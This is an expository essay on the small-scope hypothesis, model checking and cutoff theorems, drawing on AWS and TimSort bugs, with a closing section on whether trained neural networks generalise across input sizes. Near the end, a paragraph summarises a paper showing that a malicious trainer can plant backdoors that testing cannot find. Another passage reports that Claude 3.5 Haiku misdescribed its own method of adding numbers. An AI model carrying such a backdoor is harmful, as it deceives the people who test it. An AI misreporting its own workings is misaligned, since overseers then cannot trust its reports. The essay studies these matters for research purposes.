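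Demirbas had started from ChatGPT's translation of someone else's model, which treated the enactor's whole job as one atomic action, so nothing else could happen partway through and the race could not occur. The race appeared only after Demirbas split the job into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

A larger scope would not have exposed the fault in the atomic version. The enactors take plans from a queue in order, so if each finishes before another starts, the installed plan is always the newest one taken, even with ten thousand enactors. The small-scope hypothesis is about the size of the cases to check, and checking cases of any size will not reveal a fault if the model leaves out the detail responsible for it.

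### Deep bugs

A deep bug is a fault that appears only after a long trace or in a large configuration. DynamoDB had one in the system that replicates customers' data across several data centres. Tim Rath, the engineer who designed the system, had written informal proofs that it was correct and tested the code extensively with simulated network faults. He then described the design in TLA+ and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines.

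*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that TLC found that the system could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries interleaved with other work. The shortest trace showing this had 35 high-level steps, so an Alloy user who kept the default limit of ten steps would have missed it.

If a system can take any of three steps at each point, it has about 50 quadrillion traces of 35 steps. TLC can check systems to such depths because many traces lead to the same state, and it explores each state only once. The user limits the size of the configuration, such as the number of machines or messages, and TLC then follows the system for as many steps as it takes to reach every state. This works well for faults that occur only after many steps but involve few participants.

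Counters can cause much deeper bugs. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if its generator control units ran continuously for 248 days. A software counter in each unit would overflow and put the unit into a fail-safe mode, and units that had started together would enter that mode at the same time. The figure matches a 32-bit counter that adds one every hundredth of a second, since 2³¹ hundredths of a second is 248.55 days. The fault requires only one counter and no unusual input, but takes more than two billion steps to appear.

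Binary search can fail because of the same limit on integers, but here it is the array that has to be large. The algorithm finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle of the part that could still contain it. For years the Java library calculated the middle position like this:

```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

A Java `int` can't exceed 2³¹ − 1. In an array with more than 2³⁰ elements (just over a billion), the sum of the two positions that a binary search averages can pass this limit and wrap round to a negative number. The program then tries to read from a negative position and crashes. The search reaches the crash after only about thirty passes through its loop, so the trace is short even though the input is enormous.

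A modeller can make this fault easy to find by shrinking the integers. With four-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7, the search already fails on an array of five elements, because when both positions are 4, their sum wraps round to −8. But this works only if the model includes the wrap-around, because with ordinary mathematical integers the algorithm is correct at every size.

Some deep bugs build up gradually. TimSort, a sorting algorithm in the standard libraries of Java and Python, finds runs, which are stretches of the input that are already in order, and merges them. It keeps a list of the lengths of the runs it hasn't merged yet. Each length in the list should be greater than the sum of the next two, which makes the lengths grow so quickly that 40 places should be enough for any Java array.

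The Java code enforced this rule only near the end of the list. If the runs have lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the code merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks that 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and stops, although 120 is less than 80 + 45. Violations like this allow the list to grow longer than its designers had planned, and with an array of about 67 million elements, it can outgrow its 40 places and crash the program. Stijn de Gouw and colleagues discovered the error in 2015 while trying to prove the Java code correct.

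The depth of this bug depends on the property one checks. If the property is that sorting never crashes, the counterexample has tens of millions of elements, but the five runs above, with 275 elements in total, are enough to violate the property that the list always obeys its rule. A model that represents only the lengths of the runs needs five numbers to show this violation.

Other deep bugs involve a threshold. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the failure that needed more than 1,024 nodes occurred when connections to Redis exceeded an operating system limit and the code mishandled the resulting error. One of the MySQL bugs occurred under heavy load with 2,048 worker threads. A monitoring thread treated any thread that waited too long for a lock as stuck and shut down the server, although the threads were only busy.

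Testers can sometimes cross a threshold artificially. For example, HBase splits a region of a table when the region grows too large, which normally happens only after long use. A test can start the split directly. Testers can do this only for thresholds they think to test.

The AWS outage also included a threshold failure. A separate system manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines, and it must keep renewing a lease on each server. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB recovered, the system had to establish so many new leases that its attempts timed out before finishing, and the retries added to the queue. It made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. With a handful of servers and the same time limits, the work would presumably have finished in time. Reproducing this collapse therefore takes either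 a large fleet or a model with time limits scaled down to match a smaller one, whereas two enactors are enough to reproduce the original race.

### Failures that never enter the data

These studies could include only failures that someone had noticed, reported and diagnosed. Lu and colleagues searched databases of more than 500,000 bug reports for words such as "race" and "deadlock", then randomly picked about 500 reports that clearly described the cause. Their 105 bugs came from these reports. They accepted that unreported bugs might have different characteristics, but thought such bugs were probably less important.

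Gong and colleagues tested their keyword search on 100 randomly chosen changes to the kernel. Five fixed concurrency bugs, and the search found three of those five.

The 97% in the table for medical devices covers only the recalls with enough detail to determine how many conditions the failure needed. There were 109 of these among the 342 recalls, and in 106 of them the failure needed one or two conditions. Depending on the other 233 recalls, the true share that needed at most two conditions could be anywhere from 31% to 99%, though the lower figure is very unlikely.

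A failure that requires a thousand machines and a month of continuous operation is hard to diagnose, so studies like these probably undercount such failures. But developers also find many of the simplest faults before release, so those never appear in users' reports. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Yuan and colleagues give a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points for their sample, but it covers only random sampling error, not these two effects.

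Yuan and colleagues found that a unit test, a short automatic test of part of a program, could reproduce 77% of the failures they studied. But they already knew the cause of each failure from the developers' discussions and repairs. Writing a test for a known sequence of events is much easier than thinking of that sequence beforehand.

The small-scope hypothesis claims only that small counterexamples exist, so this doesn't count against it. An exhaustive check also tries every sequence, so nobody has to guess the right one. Hindsight matters more in choosing what to model. Before the AWS outage, someone would have had to decide that an enactor's pause between two steps was worth modeling, along with many other details that turned out not to matter.

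### Faults found before deployment

Engineers have used small models to find serious faults before anyone knew they existed, which is the best reply to the hindsight objection. By 2014, AWS had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The DynamoDB data-loss error had gone unnoticed in design reviews, code reviews and testing, and Rath was convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it. Model checking also found two bugs in a network algorithm for the storage service S3.

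In another case, the engineers already knew about a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. One of them spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm, and TLC then found the bug in a few seconds. This is weak evidence about finding unknown faults, since the engineer knew what to look for. The team had also designed and reviewed a repair, and TLC found a different trace on which the same problem still occurred, which is stronger evidence.

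Two AWS engineers separately modelled another algorithm in quite different styles and found the same critical bug, so the choice of model didn't always matter much. The choice of property mattered when engineers checked a model of a data structure for managing locks. The check increased their confidence in the design but missed a liveness bug, in which something that should eventually happen never does, because they had not asked TLC to look for that kind of bug.

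*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how AWS now combines small models with several other methods. Many AWS engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so teams now also use P, a language that represents a system as a group of communicating state machines. The S3 team used P while changing S3 so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early in development.

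A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code, so AWS also checks logs from running systems against their P models. In other tests, engineers run a distributed system inside a simulator that controls the timing and order of its messages, feed it large numbers of random inputs, or deliberately cause faults. Amazon ran 733 fault-injection experiments for its retail site to prepare for its 2024 Prime Day sale.

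Brooker and Desai identify metastable failures as an important kind that the usual models handle poorly. In a metastable failure, a temporary problem such as a surge in traffic pushes a system into a state from which it can't recover without help, even after the problem has gone. The collapse of the lease system during the 2025 outage fits this description. These failures depend on load and delays, which models of a design's logic usually leave out. AWS increasingly studies them with simulations that estimate how long requests will take under different loads.

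## Theorems that make a bounded check complete

For some kinds of system, a theorem gives a size such that any property of a certain kind that holds up to that size also holds at every larger size. A bounded check that reaches this size and finds no counterexample therefore proves the property. Experiments and field studies can suggest that faults with only large counterexamples are rare, but they can't rule one out in a particular system.

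Researchers call such a size a cutoff. Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham (2024), in *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic*, define it for a family of systems T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where the number might count processes, threads or the entries of an array. (Similar theorems about transformers count tokens.) The number *k* is a cutoff for the family and a property *P* if

*P* holds for every Tₙ exactly when *P* holds for all of T₁, …, Tₖ.

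*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition, in which checking the single system Tₖ is enough.

A small-model theorem applies the same idea to formulas. A model of a formula is a structure that makes it true, such as a set of objects with a relation on it. Under the theorem, if a formula of a certain kind has any model, it has one with at most *k* elements, where *k* depends only on the formula. Alloy checks a claim by searching for a model of its negation. If the negation is of the right kind and has no model up to scope *k*, the claim holds at every size.

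### Cutting a counterexample down

The false claim that every symmetric and transitive relation is reflexive has a cutoff of one. Any counterexample, however large, contains an element *a* that isn't related to itself. Deleting every other element leaves an empty relation on *a*, which is still symmetric and transitive but not reflexive. Every counterexample therefore contains a counterexample of size one, so if a check at scope one had found nothing, the claim would have been true at every size.

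This works because symmetry and transitivity are universal sentences, meaning that they begin with "for all" and never require that something exists. A universal sentence that is true of a set is true of every subset, because any combination of elements from the subset is also a combination from the full set.

The argument covers any claim whose negation has the form "there are *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ such that for all *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ …", where the rest of the formula contains no quantifiers or functions. All elements of a counterexample can be deleted except the *m* that the first part requires and any that the formula names. For example, the claim that every reflexive and symmetric relation is transitive can fail only if some *a* relates to *b* and *b* to *c* but not *a* to *c*. This involves three elements, so scope three is complete. Scope two is not enough, because the claim is true for sets of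 one or two elements.

The argument fails when the formula contains "for all *x* there is a *y*", because deleting elements may remove the *y* that some *x* needs. Restoring that *y* may require restoring another element, and so on without end. For example, a transitive relation that relates every element to something, but no element to itself, can exist only on an infinite set. "Less than" on the whole numbers is one such relation. On a finite set, following the links from one element to the next eventually leads back to an element already visited, and transitivity then relates that element to itself.

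Deleting vertices from counterexamples also fails to give a single cutoff for all colouring claims, but for a different reason. For each *k*, one can claim that two colours are enough for every graph with no odd ring of fewer than 2*k* + 1 vertices. The smallest counterexample is a ring of 2*k* + 1 vertices. Deleting any vertex leaves a path, which two colours can cover, so no smaller part of the ring is a counterexample. The cutoff for each claim is 2*k* + 1, which grows without limit as *k* increases.

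### Any number of processes

Designers of distributed systems usually want a property to hold for any number of processes. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can decide this in general, even if the system is finite for each number of processes and a model checker could check each case separately.

For any computer program, we can build a family of systems in which the *n*-th system runs the program for *n* steps and raises an alarm if it has halted. Each system needs only limited time and memory. Some system raises the alarm if and only if the program eventually halts. An algorithm that could decide, for every such family, whether any system raises the alarm would therefore decide whether every program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

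A cutoff theorem therefore has to restrict the kind of system it covers. E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved one of the best-known results in 1995, for identical processes in a ring. The processes pass around a single token, a marker that gives its holder permission to act. If processes use a shared resource only while they hold the token, no two ever use it at once. The size of ring that one has to check depends on which processes the property mentions.

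| Processes that the property mentions | Ring size to check |
|---|---|
| Any one process | 2 |
| Any two neighbours | 3 |
| Any two processes | 4 |
| Any two neighbours and a third process | 5 |

Each size is the number of processes that the property mentions, plus one for each gap between them. A long stretch of other processes affects the rest of the ring only by taking the token at one end and eventually releasing it at the other, and a single process can do the same. For instance, *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) considers the requirement that no two processes ever receive a grant at once and that every request eventually leads to a grant. A ring of four processes is enough to check this for all larger rings.

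The theorem doesn't cover properties that count steps, because a long stretch of processes takes more steps to pass the token than one process does. It also requires that the token carry no information. Jaber and colleagues note that the general problem becomes undecidable if the token can have one of two values. That single bit lets the processes build up a joint computation as the token goes round.

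In 2000, Emerson and Vineet Kahlon proved cutoffs for guarded protocols, in which a process can take certain steps only if the other processes satisfy a condition called a guard. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (Jacobs and Sakr, 2017) gives an example in which processes share data. Each process is idle, trying to read, reading, trying to write or writing. It can start reading only if no other process is writing, and can start writing only if no other process is reading or writing.

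Suppose that two of a thousand such processes could somehow end up writing at once. Replay the run with only those two. Every guard that they passed required the *absence* of other processes from some state, so it is still satisfied, and the same fault occurs. Emerson and Kahlon's general cutoff for properties of *k* processes is *k* + 1, provided that the system can't deadlock, which means reaching a point where no process can move. (Properties of endless runs may need the extra process to keep the system moving.)

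Detecting deadlocks requires a larger cutoff, because deleting a process may unblock the others. Emerson and Kahlon's cutoff for deadlocks grows in proportion to the number of states each process has. Their results are also of little use for showing that every process that tries to read eventually succeeds, because they don't assume that each process gets its turn. Without that assumption, the claim is obviously false.

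Other guards require that some process *is* in a given state. A smaller system then needs a stand-in for each process whose presence mattered, and older cutoffs allowed for one stand-in in every possible state. Jacobs and Sakr proved that one stand-in for each distinct guard is enough for many properties, which gives a cutoff of *k* + 1 plus the number of guards. This can make a check feasible when each process has a hundred states but the others can react to only two of them. A complicated process can therefore still have a small cutoff if the other processes can detect little about its state.

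### Values that a program only copies

*Towards a small model theorem for data independent systems in Alloy* (Momtahan, 2005) proves a theorem about data-independent types. A system is data-independent in a type if it only inputs, outputs and assigns values of that type and compares them for equality. For example, a mail server is data-independent in the text of messages if it stores and forwards them without reading them. The theorem gives a threshold number of values for such a type, which can be calculated from the model. If Alloy finds no counterexample at the threshold, allowing more values of that type will not produce one.

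The threshold depends on how many values have to be different for a fault to show. Suppose a store only copies values, and the property is that a read returns the last value written. If only one value exists, every read looks correct. Two values are enough to expose any fault, because a run that returns the wrong value still does so after the correct value is relabelled 0 and all the others 1. A store that also compares values may need a higher threshold, because the relabelling can make two different values equal and so change how the store behaves.

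According to the abstract of *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, a talk on this work, the aim is to reduce dependence on the small-scope hypothesis. The theorem does this one type at a time. It gives no threshold for a type whose values the system adds up or sorts, and the number of messages in the mail server's queue needs a separate argument.

### How long a trace has to be

A bounded check of a system's behaviour also has to stop after some number of steps. If the number of processes is fixed and the system has finitely many states, there is a maximum length for the shortest path from one state to another. This maximum is called the diameter of the state space. If the system can reach a bad state, it can do so within that many steps. Checking all traces up to the diameter is therefore complete for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens.

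A system with *N* states has a diameter of at most *N* − 1, because a shortest path never visits a state twice. But *N* is usually enormous, and finding the actual diameter is difficult for a SAT solver. The solver would have to show that *for every* state reachable in *d* + 1 steps *there is* a path of at most *d* steps, and SAT cannot directly express that combination.

It is easier to ask the solver for a trace of *d* steps that never repeats a state. If there is none, checking traces of fewer than *d* steps is enough. But this limit can be much too high. If each of a million states leads directly to all the others, the diameter is 1, yet a trace can run for 999,999 steps without repeating a state.

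The model checker TLC doesn't need the diameter in advance, because it continues until it has reached every state. Its result is complete for the chosen number of machines, but not for any larger number. Even when the diameter can be calculated, it may be too large to use. For a system with a counter like the one in the Boeing 787's generator units, it is more than two billion steps.

For some voting algorithms, the same limit on the number of important steps holds for any number of participants. Eichler and Jacobs (2026) build on such a limit in *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms*, which covers algorithms that must work even if some participants are malicious. In the simplest of these, each of *n* participants votes 0 or 1 and accepts a value once that value has at least *n* − *t* votes, where *t* is the maximum number of faulty participants allowed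 and *n* is more than 3*t*.

The vote counts never go down, so once a count passes a threshold it stays past it. If an algorithm's steps depend on *k* such thresholds, the set of thresholds passed can change at most *k* times in a run, however long the run is. A solver can therefore divide the run into at most *k* + 1 stretches, each with the same kinds of step available throughout. The solver can also leave *n*, the number of participants, as an unknown, so the check covers every *n* without a cutoff.

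Eichler and Jacobs add synchronous steps, in which all participants move together, and use them to shorten their models. For instance, one algorithm uses the simple vote as a subroutine, which they replace with a single synchronous step. A solver then checks that the shorter model can still reach everything that the original could reach outside the subroutine. If the shorter model is safe, so is the original. A counterexample in the shorter model could be a false alarm, however, because that model may also allow behaviour that the original doesn't.

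Adding synchronous steps makes the general problem undecidable. Eichler and Jacobs still give a complete check for algorithms with *m* layers in which participants never return to an earlier layer and each synchronous step moves everyone to a later one. (A participant may also stop for good in a final layer.) Runs of these algorithms have at most *m* − 1 synchronous steps, so checking runs up to that bound is complete. If an algorithm keeps returning to its first round, the check covers only as many synchronous steps as the user chooses.

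### Cutoffs that exist but don't help

Lotan and colleagues explain why a cutoff always exists for any given family of systems and safety property. If every system in the family is safe, any number is a cutoff; otherwise, the size of the smallest unsafe system is a cutoff. But using this argument to find a cutoff requires knowing whether the family is safe, which is what the cutoff was supposed to establish. No algorithm can calculate a cutoff for every family, because a model checker could then test the systems up to that size and decide the problem that Apt and Kozen proved undecidable.

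Oetsch and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that no algorithm can decide whether passing at a given scope implies correctness. Their theorem holds even for Horn programs, which are lists of rules without any "not". For example, two rules can define when one town is reachable from another. Town B is reachable from town A if a road joins them, or if B is reachable from some town C that is reachable from A. The theorem still holds if another Horn program defines the correct answers.

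To see why, suppose there were such an algorithm. We could apply it to scope one, then scope two, and so on, until it answered yes. If the program is correct, it would answer yes immediately, and if the program is wrong, it would answer yes once the scope was large enough to make a test fail. Running all the tests at that scope would then determine whether the two programs always agree, but Oded Shmueli had already proved in 1987 that no algorithm can determine this.

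Even when an algorithm can calculate a cutoff, the cutoff may be far too large to check. In a broadcast protocol, one process sends a message and all the others react at once. An algorithm can decide whether such a protocol ever reaches a bad state, but Jaber and colleagues point out that the cutoffs can grow faster than any primitive recursive function of the size of a process. These functions include 2ⁿ and even a tower of *n* twos, each the exponent of the one below.

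Their own example is much milder. The first broadcast puts its sender on a ring of three states and every other process on a ring of five. Each later broadcast permanently removes its sender, which comes from the ring of five, and moves every other process one state round its ring. A final broadcast can cause the error only when the process on the small ring is in its third state and the remaining processes are in the fifth state of theirs.

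The small ring reaches its third state after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 moves, and the large ring reaches its fifth after 4, 9 and 14. Both rings are first in those states at the same time after 14 moves, which use up 14 processes. One more process is on the small ring, and another has to send the final broadcast, so the error needs at least 16 processes, and a bounded check of up to 15 would miss it. Similar rings of 99 and 100 states would require 9,901 processes.

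Jaber and colleagues also give conditions that keep cutoffs small. Roughly, a process must be able to reach the state in question without needing another process to be in a particular state. One of their examples is a network of smoke detectors that should choose at most two detectors to report a fire. Three detectors reporting at once would violate this property, and the cutoff is three.

The cutoffs for their seven test systems ranged from two to five, and each check took less than 20 seconds. Direct checks of the same systems with more than nine processes all exceeded a 30-minute limit. One system was a landing protocol proposed by NASA, in which each aircraft has 24 states, so a system can have a small cutoff even if its processes aren't trivial. But Jaber and colleagues chose systems that meet their conditions, so the results don't show how many real designs meet them.

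Some other properties may have no cutoff. In *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, Horn and Sangnier (2020) study networks of processes that interact in pairs. They define a cutoff as a number of processes above which every network has some run that brings all its processes to a final state. If processes can finish only in pairs, an odd number of them can never all finish, so no cutoff exists. Horn and Sangnier proved that an algorithm can decide whether a cutoff exists, but if one process acts as a leader, the time needed can exceed any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

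### Removing one element at a time

Most cutoff theorems cover a class of systems, and a designer's system may fall outside it. Lotan and colleagues instead help a user prove a cutoff for one system and one property. The user describes how to remove a single element from any system larger than *k*. A solver then checks that the smaller system can start in a matching state, that it can answer each step of the larger one with a matching step or no step, and that a violation in the larger system is still a violation in the smaller one. If so, any violation in a system larger than *k* implies one in a smaller system, and repeating the argument leads to a violation in a system of size *k* or less.

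One of their examples is a tree of computers. Each computer finishes only after all its children have reported that they have finished, and then reports to its parent. The property is that when the root has finished, every computer has. Suppose the root has finished but some computer *c* hasn't. The user's rule is to delete any computer other than the root and *c*, and to redirect the reports that passed through it. The solver confirms that the violation is still there after the deletion, so the cutoff is two. The property holds in a tree of two computers because the root has to wait for its only child, so it holds in every finite tree.

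The property can fail if the tree is infinite. First-order logic allows a tree in which infinitely many computers lie below the root but none directly below it, much as there is no smallest number greater than zero. The root then has no children to wait for, so it can finish at once, which violates the property. Tools that reason directly in first-order logic can't rule out such trees. Removing one element at a time avoids the problem because the method works only for finite systems.

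In another example, any number of threads each add one to a shared counter and later subtract one, and the counter must never become negative. Deleting a thread means undoing its contribution to the counter, and the cutoff is one thread. Across the eight protocols and programs in the study, the cutoffs ranged from one to four, and every check took under ten seconds.

The user still has to invent the deletion rule, which can be as hard as proving the property directly. For a simple lock server, the rule needed an extra condition strong enough to prove the property without any cutoff. The method can also fail when deleting an element changes a shared variable that other elements depend on, because the smaller system may then be unable to match those elements' steps.

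### A cutoff for translating designs

*Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (Lúcio, April 2026) proves a cutoff theorem for part of DSLTrans, a language for writing programs that translate one kind of design into another, such as class diagrams into Java code. A typical property is that every class in the diagram has a matching declaration in the Java code.

Suppose a huge diagram contains a class with no matching declaration. We can reduce the diagram to that class, the parts that the relevant translation rules use together with it, and whatever else a valid diagram must contain. Because the rules only ever add to the output, the smaller diagram produces part of the original output and nothing new, so the declaration is still missing.

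Counting the parts kept gives the cutoff. One of Lúcio's three formulas for it is

*K* = *p*(1 + (*m* − 1)*rd*)(*a* + 1).

Here *p* is the number of elements in the larger of the property's two patterns (one for the input and one for the output), *m* is the largest number of input elements that any one rule uses, and *r* is the number of relevant rules. The rules run in layers, and *d* is the depth of the dependencies between layers. The last variable, *a*, is the largest number of extra elements that a valid diagram must contain because of any one element. If *p* and *m* are 2, *r* is 3, and *d* and *a* are 1, the formula gives 16 elements. For realistic translations it can give hundreds, but Lúcio also calculates a separate limit for each class of element. In one case this replaced a bound of 735 with an effective limit of 6 per class.

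The proof requires that no rule apply only when something is absent. Such a rule might run on the smaller diagram but not on the larger one, and create the missing declaration. Rules that delete output could cause the same problem. The theorem also excludes rules that follow chains of links of any length, because the fault might then depend on the whole chain. It excludes properties that require something to be absent or unique, since discarding part of the diagram may remove the output that violated them.

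Lúcio tested 899 properties of 29 translations. The tool proved 552 of them, found counterexamples to 345 and ran out of time on two. Many of the counterexamples were expected, because the tests deliberately included false properties.

These proofs also require every attribute of an element, such as a name or a number, to have a finite range of values. Real attributes often don't, so the tool replaces their values with a few representative ones. Proofs about which elements exist and how they are linked still hold for the real translation. A proof about exact values holds only if the representatives preserve the differences that matter. If they don't, the check could miss a fault like the one that appears only when a program multiplies 65,536 by 65,536.

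## Why small cases represent large ones in written code, and what changes when a rule is learned

Small cases expose most seeded faults even in programs that no cutoff theorem covers, probably because of how people write programs. A program is short and makes few distinctions. Its loops run the same lines on inputs of every size, and it treats objects of one kind alike. Its author's mistakes usually involve some small arrangement of data that large inputs also contain. When all of this is true, a fault that breaks a large case will usually break a small one too. Nobody writes the rule that a trained neural network follows, so that rule may not meet any of these conditions.

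### A short text makes few distinctions

A method that removes a value from a search tree handles only a few situations. The node holding the value may have no children, one child or two, and if it has two, the replacement value may be one step away or several. All of these situations occur in trees of six nodes or fewer. A larger tree mostly makes the program take the same branches again.

But even a very short program can go wrong late. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram examined Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each machine's program was a table with six entries. Of these machines, 8,934 correctly add one to any number. Others give correct answers at first, but all of them fail by 15, some not until 15 itself, so checking the numbers up to 15 is enough for programs this short. A similar limit exists for every program length, because each length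 has finitely many programs. But no algorithm can calculate all of these limits, just as none can calculate every cutoff.

This argument gives almost no reassurance about a language model. The code that runs the model is short, but the model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, and even a small model such as Meta's Llama-3-8B has eight billion of them. A network with that many weights can make an enormous number of distinctions, but it may still compute something that ten lines of code could express.

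### The same lines run at every size

A program that handles lists of any length can't contain a separate case for each length, so it needs a loop or recursion. If the loop mishandles its third step, every list long enough to reach that step can expose the fault. Some sorting libraries switch to a different method above a certain length, so checking only short lists may never test the second method. But the switch is visible in the code, so a tester can check lengths above and below it.

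Transformers have something similar to a loop, because they apply the same weights at every position. A transformer that learns a rule for comparing each token with the previous one can apply that rule throughout the input. However, the network also receives information about position, so it need not use the same rule at every length.

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each of 1,024 positions has its own list of learned numbers. If the training texts had never exceeded 500 tokens, training would not have fitted the numbers for later positions to any example. Many newer models instead calculate positions with a fixed formula, which avoids unfitted numbers. But distances between tokens greater than any in training can still produce new combinations of values.

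A network can treat neighbouring sizes of a problem differently. To close brackets in code, a programmer would count the open ones and close them in a loop. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models lines of Python that needed one to four closing brackets. These models have a separate token for each number of brackets, so each size requires a different answer. All seven were always right for one and two brackets, so a check that stopped at two would have found no fault, but the four GPT-2 models were never right for four.

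The researchers then tested how well individual parts of each model predicted the right token. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 attention heads reached 70% accuracy for at least one size. Of these, 27 did so for only one size, and one did so for all four. That head was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96%. So CodeLlama contained a general rule, but less reliable parts sometimes outweighed it. Strengthening the more reliable parts raised some models' accuracy from zero to around 100%.

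There is indirect evidence that a newer model also changes its method with length. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked three models to add pairs of increasingly long numbers. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 fell along a smooth curve, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were erratic. The researchers suspected that Pro was using different algorithms for different lengths. When their prompt required one particular algorithm, Pro's accuracy followed the curve too. This fits their explanation, although they didn't examine the model's internal calculations.

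### Objects of one kind are interchangeable

A program that only stores and copies names can't treat Anna differently from Ben unless its code mentions one of them. Alloy's symmetry breaking and Momtahan's theorem about data-independent types both rely on this interchangeability. If a program reverses a list of three interchangeable tokens, we need to check only five patterns (all three the same, all three different, and the three ways in which exactly two match) instead of trillions of lists.

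This saving isn't safe in a transformer, which has a separate list of learned numbers for every token in its vocabulary, so two names that should be interchangeable can affect the calculation differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model classified them reliably, but partly by using actors' names that happened to appear more often in one kind of review. Replacing the name with one associated with the opposite kind often reversed the classification. The replacement didn't make the review longer or more complicated, so a limit on length would not have separated the failures from the successes.

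Training can still teach a network to treat different objects alike. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same small group of neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. (A neuron is a unit that produces a single number in the network's calculation.) But sharing these neurons didn't make the results equally reliable. The model was right about 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours, even though no question went further than one full cycle.

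### Mistakes concern shapes that recur at every size

Programmers who forget that a node may have no left child will write code that mishandles such nodes in trees of any size. A fault that affects only lists of 7,313 entries would normally arise only if they wrote that number in the code or ran into a limit of the machine. If most faulty code is nearly correct, as the competent programmer hypothesis holds, faults tied to one arbitrary large case should be rare.

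During training, a network can memorise some examples separately. These exceptions may be short, such as a sum of four tokens, or long, such as a document of four thousand. Finding a short exception does not help to find a long one, because the two need not have a common cause.

Training can also replace memorised answers with a general rule. Researchers found this in a small network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. One reason may be that many training methods penalise large weights, and a compact rule that covers all the examples can need less total weight than a separate answer for each. But this bias towards simplicity doesn't guarantee a rule that works at every size, since what is simple for a transformer may not be simple in code. One conjecture is that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a language suited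 to transformers can solve the task.

Deliberate faults need not show up in small inputs either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a fault that no efficient testing will find. Limiting input size doesn't help, because the inputs that trigger the fault can be of ordinary length, and there are too many inputs of that length to test them all.

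### How language models add

Arithmetic is useful for comparing the two views because the general rule is known. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on simple problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3 has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so each problem was four tokens long.

To find the important parts of the model, the researchers replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how the probability of the answer changed. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough in each of the later layers, or stages of calculation.

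The researchers matched 91% of these important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron was especially active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a number's remainder on division, or to particular digits. Many neurons together pick out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though no single neuron does. Accuracy on problems that fitted a pattern started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points when the researchers switched off the neurons for that pattern.

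Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and a table of memorised answers. When the model got a problem wrong, it usually still had neurons relevant to that problem. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more such neurons on average, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. This kind of failure doesn't correspond to a missing case in a program and has no obvious connection with size.

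A complete check is possible for problems this short, because only about half a million additions of non-negative whole numbers have a result of at most 1,000. But the experiment doesn't show how the models add longer numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently. The models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

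In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines rough and exact methods to add numbers. They approximated the model's calculation with units that were easier to interpret, then traced which units activated which others. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway produced an estimate near 92, while another used the last digits to get a final digit of 5, and only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying a one.

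The unit for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in different kinds of text, including astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing that unit with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. So a network can reuse parts of even a piecemeal method in many contexts.

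*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that finding a crude heuristic doesn't rule out a reliable procedure, because several heuristics together can be exact. In Claude's method for addition, for example, once the last digit is known to be 5, the possible answers are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to identify the sum. But larger sums require a proportionally more precise estimate. The estimate can be off by almost 5% for a sum near 100, but only by about 0.0005% for a sum near a million. Unless the network splits long numbers into smaller parts, a method that is exact for two digits will probably fail for seven.

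### Evidence for shared mechanisms

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared how three Llama models solved the same problems written as symbols, Python code and short stories. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, which gives more support to the idea that networks reuse one mechanism.

For problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, the researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They concluded that the failures came from different activity in shared neurons rather than from separate mechanisms. However, they copied activity from the stage where the model produces its answer, so they may largely have copied the answer itself. The result shows that the formats share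 the last part of the calculation, but is weaker evidence of where the failed attempts went wrong.

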